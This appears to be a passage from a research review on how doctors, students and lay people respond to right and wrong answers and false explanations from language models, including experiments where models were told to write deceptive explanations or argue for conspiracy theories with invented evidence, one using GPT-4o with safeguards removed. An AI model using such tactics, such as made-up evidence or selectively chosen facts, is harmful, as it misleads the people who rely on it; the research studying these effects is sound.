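In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations, and their results are the best evidence that explanations can help experts. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some radiologists had no AI help, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis. It gives ranges because the rates differed between cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

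| What radiologists saw | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They did follow right diagnoses more often. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning got better advice. They still did better in a regression that adjusted for this, but their advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three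 formats were equally right or equally wrong.

Errors in the step-by-step reasoning did not make these radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. They followed it 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct. In the other two formats, they followed correct diagnoses 9 to 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was incorrect, but those were different cases and may have been harder.

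*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that expertise protects readers. A separate program diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and GPT-4V wrote explanations of the diagnoses. Among 623 lay people, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, these explanations added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right diagnosis and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. At those rates, the explanations would help overall if the program were right more than 58% of the time, and it was right 83% of the time. Wrong diagnoses hardly affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, who had a harder task with dozens of possible conditions.

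But without help, those physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI somewhat more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that experience matters, because the task was the same. The share of physicians who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation before forming their own opinion.

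### Too little time, or no way to check

Doctors may accept a false explanation because they have no time to check it, or because they lack the information to do so. One of Khanna's cases described a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and needed a drug for his blood fats. GPT-4o favoured atorvastatin, compared his readings with recommended limits and wrote that statins should come first. A student could check the readings against the question, but checking the limits and the order of treatment required knowledge of clinical guidelines, which the explanation did not cite. Fok and Weld propose that explanations help when readers can use them to verify the answer. Their proposal concerns the lack of information, not the lack of time.

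None of these experiments varied the time limit or access to the relevant guidelines, so they cannot show whether doctors mainly lack time or cannot check an explanation from its text alone. Researchers could test this by giving doctors identical wrong advice with reasons and varying the two conditions independently. If doctors mainly lack time, a longer limit should help even those who have only the explanation. If they cannot check the text by itself, extra time would do little for those doctors, but the guidelines would help.

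Shortage of time is unlikely to be the whole reason participants followed wrong advice. Khanna's students had under four minutes per case, so they may well have been rushed. But the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and could use their normal reference material, Spitzer's radiologists had no upper time limit, and both groups still followed wrong advice. People without a deadline can still hurry, however. They may also have the time and the means to check but see no need, as Lane and colleagues suspect of their screeners. To detect that, researchers would have to record what participants open and how long they spend on it.

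A cited source can mislead readers by appearing to support a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then read an AI's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought at least one passage supported the AI gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support.

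These physicians evidently did check the citations, and doing so protected them when the citations were irrelevant. More time might not have helped in the other cases. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive passages at random, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light rating each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The lights may have helped physicians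 decide which recommendations to check closely, or physicians may simply have rejected any that were marked as doubtful. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by deliberately giving some recommendations the wrong light, since physicians who were really checking would overrule it.

Another useful design pairs both right and wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. If doctors respond to errors in the explanation when the diagnosis is unchanged, they must have had enough time and information to notice them. If they do not respond, they may have lacked either one. *Fool Me Once* (2024) tested such combinations with 85 doctors and medical students, who examined chest X-rays. They performed worse when the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained many errors, and they tended to agree with wrong diagnoses when the explanation was correct. They apparently noticed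 some of the false statements, but counted them against correct diagnoses.

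## Explanations made false on purpose

The doctors and students in *Fool Me Once* did worse when a right diagnosis came with a faulty explanation. Naturally occurring errors rarely show this effect clearly, because false explanations mostly accompany wrong answers, as they did in the *CANDY* fact-checks. If a reader rejects such an answer, researchers will find it hard to tell whether the answer or the explanation was the reason. To separate the two, they can attach a deliberately false explanation to a right answer, or show the same wrong answer to some readers with an explanation and to others without one.

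### False reasons for right answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people in the United States classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six pictures alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The help came from GPT-4o, and the researchers made sure its answers were always right. They also had it write true explanations, which described features of the correct style, and false ones, which drew on features of the other styles. They excluded falsehoods that participants could have spotted just by looking at the picture, but during the twelve pictures participants could reopen a description of the three styles and check the explanation against it.

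At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions against the correct features. Each group had 40 people.

| Help with the twelve pictures | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and true explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
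| Answer and false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the work, people with false explanations were 6.5 points less accurate than people with true ones, a significant difference. They were only 1.9 points less accurate than people who saw the answer alone, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's answers were all correct, so participants with false explanations must have overruled a right answer 14% of the time. True explanations reassured some of the doubters, but false ones had about the same effect as no explanation. Readers therefore reacted differently to true and false explanations, but they may not have recognized the falsehoods, since an explanation that describes Art Deco features also gives readers a reason to choose Art Deco.

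The participants' descriptions of the styles are the best evidence that some of them believed what they read. Those who had seen false explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the answers. They also scored below the other two groups, but those differences were not significant. A false reason for calling apple cores safe could do the same kind of harm, because the reader would get the right answer but learn something untrue.

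The results of Spitzer and colleagues don't establish their further conclusion that false explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone. Once the help stopped, people who had seen false explanations classified pictures about as well as those who had seen only answers, and the 9.2-point gap between them and the group with true explanations just missed significance (*p* = .085). The paper also cites the drop in accuracy when the help stopped, but this was almost the same after false explanations (22.7 points) as after answers alone (22.5 points), and most of it must come from losing an assistant that was never wrong.

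In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues also paired right answers with misleading explanations. They gave 19 logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. The program answered 13 puzzles correctly, with good explanations for seven and misleading ones for six. In one puzzle, which asked for the odd word out in a list, it correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

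Students were much less accurate on the puzzles with misleading explanations, though hardly less confident. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that the students did not realize the explanations were misleading. If so, it is odd that they rejected the right answers. A false rule might have led them to another option, since a student who believed the rule about colours could have looked for a word that wasn't a colour. But the good and misleading explanations were for different puzzles, and the six with misleading explanations may have been harder. The difference in confidence was also close to significant (*p* = .086), so with so few students, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they noticed nothing.

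The least accurate students seemed to suffer most from the misleading explanations. However, Cabitza and colleagues identified these students by their accuracy in the same experiment, so part of the difference comes from how they were selected.

### Reasons to believe false headlines

A false explanation can be more harmful when the answer is also wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation.

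The explanations came from GPT-3, a long-outdated model. The researchers had it complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for every headline, checked the results, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. A deceptive explanation always supported a wrong verdict. Unlike the experiment with the buildings, this one therefore can't separate the effect of a false explanation from the effect of a wrong answer, but it can show what the explanation adds.

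Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or almost half, so most of the total effect came from the verdicts themselves.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The paper's title makes this claim, but the difference does not show that lies are more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point but can lower it by three. If participants' initial ratings tended to lean toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. The researchers also had not planned this comparison.

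Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the reasons would prove the verdict if they were true. Participants believed false headlines significantly less when a deceptive explanation was invalid (an estimate of −0.35). Danry and colleagues conclude that readers can resist bad logic and that teaching people to recognize it might protect them.

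The results for true headlines make this harder to accept. A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that it is false, so readers who spotted the bad logic should have believed the headline more. The estimate was in the direction of less belief (−0.31), but it was not significant. Participants may have believed any headline a little less after reading an invalid explanation, whether the explanation was for or against the headline. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones belonged to different headlines.

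Participants who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no harder to mislead than others.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In a conversation, a model can answer objections and add evidence, which might make it more convincing or give people more chances to notice false claims. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, one participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, presented made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims, and confidence fell to 10%.

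The 3,996 American participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against it. The first of the four studies used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two studies. Another AI system with access to the web checked the models' claims.

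| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so readers who could tell good evidence from bad should have shifted more when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first two studies, the average shifts were about the same size in both directions. Large shifts, however, were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory.

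People's opinions of the arguments did not favour the truth either. In the first study, they rated the strength of the case for a conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5 and the case against at 3.84. (A later analysis pooling all four studies reports better overall evaluations for models arguing against conspiracies, which is hard to square with the separate results.)

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and hardly changed the effect of its arguments against one. In about 15% of conversations, the instruction led GPT-4o not to argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

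The model could still persuade people with mostly true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A model can pick out facts that look suspicious and leave out the context that makes them innocent. Fact-checking each claim would not expose such an argument, and the argument would not count as a hallucinated explanation under this report's definition.

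The fourth study compared newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of these three, the more persuasive models made a smaller share of false claims, at 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. The models differ in many respects, but the comparison provides no evidence that lying more makes a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

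After the first study, a new conversation rebutting the false claims lowered participants' belief from its raised level to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a program that had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to find the errors in it. People who read a hallucinated explanation at home rarely get such a correction.

### Assistants with a record of being wrong

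In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone, such as whether a sealed jar of flies weighs more when the flies land, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

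In one experiment with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, it always argued for a wrong answer to the question the student had got right with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students learned the correct answer after every round, and others never did. Some had no conversation, only a hint that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong answer in the fifth round.

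| First four rounds | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Assistant always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned quickly, and acceptance of the always-wrong assistant's last answer dropped to 21%.

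But feedback also made students more likely to be misled by the other assistant. After seeing it proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer for its false one, compared with 38% of students who had no feedback. With about 50 students in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback taught students how far to trust the assistant but not how to recognize a false argument. This may be why feedback after every choice did so little for Marusich's participants. Their AI was right about 70% of the time, which gave them no reason to reject any particular answer.

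Conversations persuaded far more students than hints did, so the arguments mattered as well as the answer. They also seem to have informed students somewhat. In the first four rounds without feedback, students who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and in the first conversation the gap was only 6 points (65% against 59%), so part of the overall gap may come from impressions of the assistant that students formed along the way.

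In an earlier experiment in the series, participants rated an always-wrong assistant as slightly less accurate than an always-right one but accepted its last answer about as often. They received no feedback, and the last question was one they had been unsure about. When rating how often the assistant had said something incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. They accepted the last answer 90% of the time from the always-right assistant and 89% of the time from the always-wrong one.

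As in Danry's experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable were no harder to mislead. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were misled somewhat less.

### When truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues report limited evidence that an AI persuades people more easily of true answers than of false ones. Yet when they pooled their experiments, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, a significant difference. The table shows why both statements hold. It covers only conversations in which the participant had started with the opposite answer and could not tell from the assistant's record whether it was right.

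| Adviser | Participants' confidence beforehand | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversations | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| AI, final conversations | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| **AI, all** | **65%** | **81%** | **71%** | **10** |
| **Human, all** | **88%** | **59%** | **34%** | **25** |

Truth's advantage averaged 10 points but was larger when people were more confident. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 point for people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Almost all of this difference came from people who were initially right. The AI talked them out of their correct answer about 82% of the time when they were 50% sure and 60% of the time when they were 90% sure.

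Stubbornness alone would not explain this, because confident people who saw only a hint resisted false answers no better than true ones. They apparently needed an argument to find fault with. But even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where the advantage was smallest. Costello's participants, who had all chosen a theory they were unsure about, fit the same pattern.

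Part of the advantage came from conversations in which the AI conceded. One question was when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled it on day 10. The answer is day 9, but in some conversations the AI had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in more than half of them. Across all the experiments, it conceded in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a true one. Leaving out the 12 concessions in the pooled conversations narrows the gap from 10 points to 8, which is just short of statistical significance.

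Human advisers, who were other participants, succeeded 59% of the time with true answers and 34% with false ones. People were therefore more likely to accept a false answer from the AI than a true one from a person. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human advisers faced participants who were more confident on average. In the final round of the one experiment that used both AI and human advisers, GPT-5 succeeded with 78% of true answers and 63% of false ones, and humans with 65% and 33%. The gap between true and false answers was still about twice as wide for humans as for GPT-5, but that difference was not statistically significant.

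At those rates, if advisers were right half the time, people would decide correctly 58% of the time with GPT-5 and 66% with a human. If advisers were right 95% of the time, the figures would be 76% and 65%. People are therefore better off with the less persuasive human advisers only when the advice is often wrong.

Some of that weakness may come from reluctance to lie or difficulty doing it. Human advisers defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time when they were honestly mistaken, having first chosen that answer themselves, but only 26% of the time when they had first chosen the true one.

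### From planted errors to accidental ones

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the false explanations or told a model to produce them, as Ajwani did with explanations of wrong answers and Sharma with false justifications. A model told which side to take can produce the most convincing case for it, but when chatbot users get a hallucinated explanation, usually nobody has told the model to defend a falsehood.

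Some researchers also selected which false explanations to use. Danry and colleagues ranked GPT-3's attempts by how closely they matched the headline's meaning and how little they repeated themselves, then kept the best. Spitzer and colleagues excluded falsehoods that participants could have spotted by looking at the picture. Accidental errors are not filtered this way. Anyone who reread the post could see that OpenChat had invented the insult, and three of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The experiments probably overestimate how often people believe clumsy errors like these.

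Other accidental errors are harder to notice than a planted case because the rest of the argument is sound. In a study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations when it defended a true answer, and in 96% when it defended a false one. Nearly half of the 4.8% came from a question about whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. GPT-5 repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high at that scale, when it would be about 0.04 mm. A reader who checked a few claims would have a fair chance of catching the planted case, but could easily miss a single wrong figure in an otherwise correct argument. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed the figure.

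Costello's third study gives a rough idea of how common such slips are. GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate and was arguing against theories that were mostly false, so it had little need to invent anything. Even so, an AI fact-checker rated 4.0% of its claims false, though the checker may have been wrong about some of them. A conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%.

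The same study suggests that an instruction to be accurate can only stop a model from writing claims it can identify as false. The instruction removed most of the deliberate falsehoods GPT-4o wrote when arguing for conspiracies, but when it argued against them, its share of false claims fell only from 4.5% to 4.0%. The instruction could still prevent some accidental errors, since GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims about primes, senators and flights when asked about them separately.

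Feedback has a different limit. It protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but most accidental errors come from assistants that are usually right. People who encounter those errors are more like the students who had seen the assistant proved right four times, and those students were the most likely to accept its false answer.
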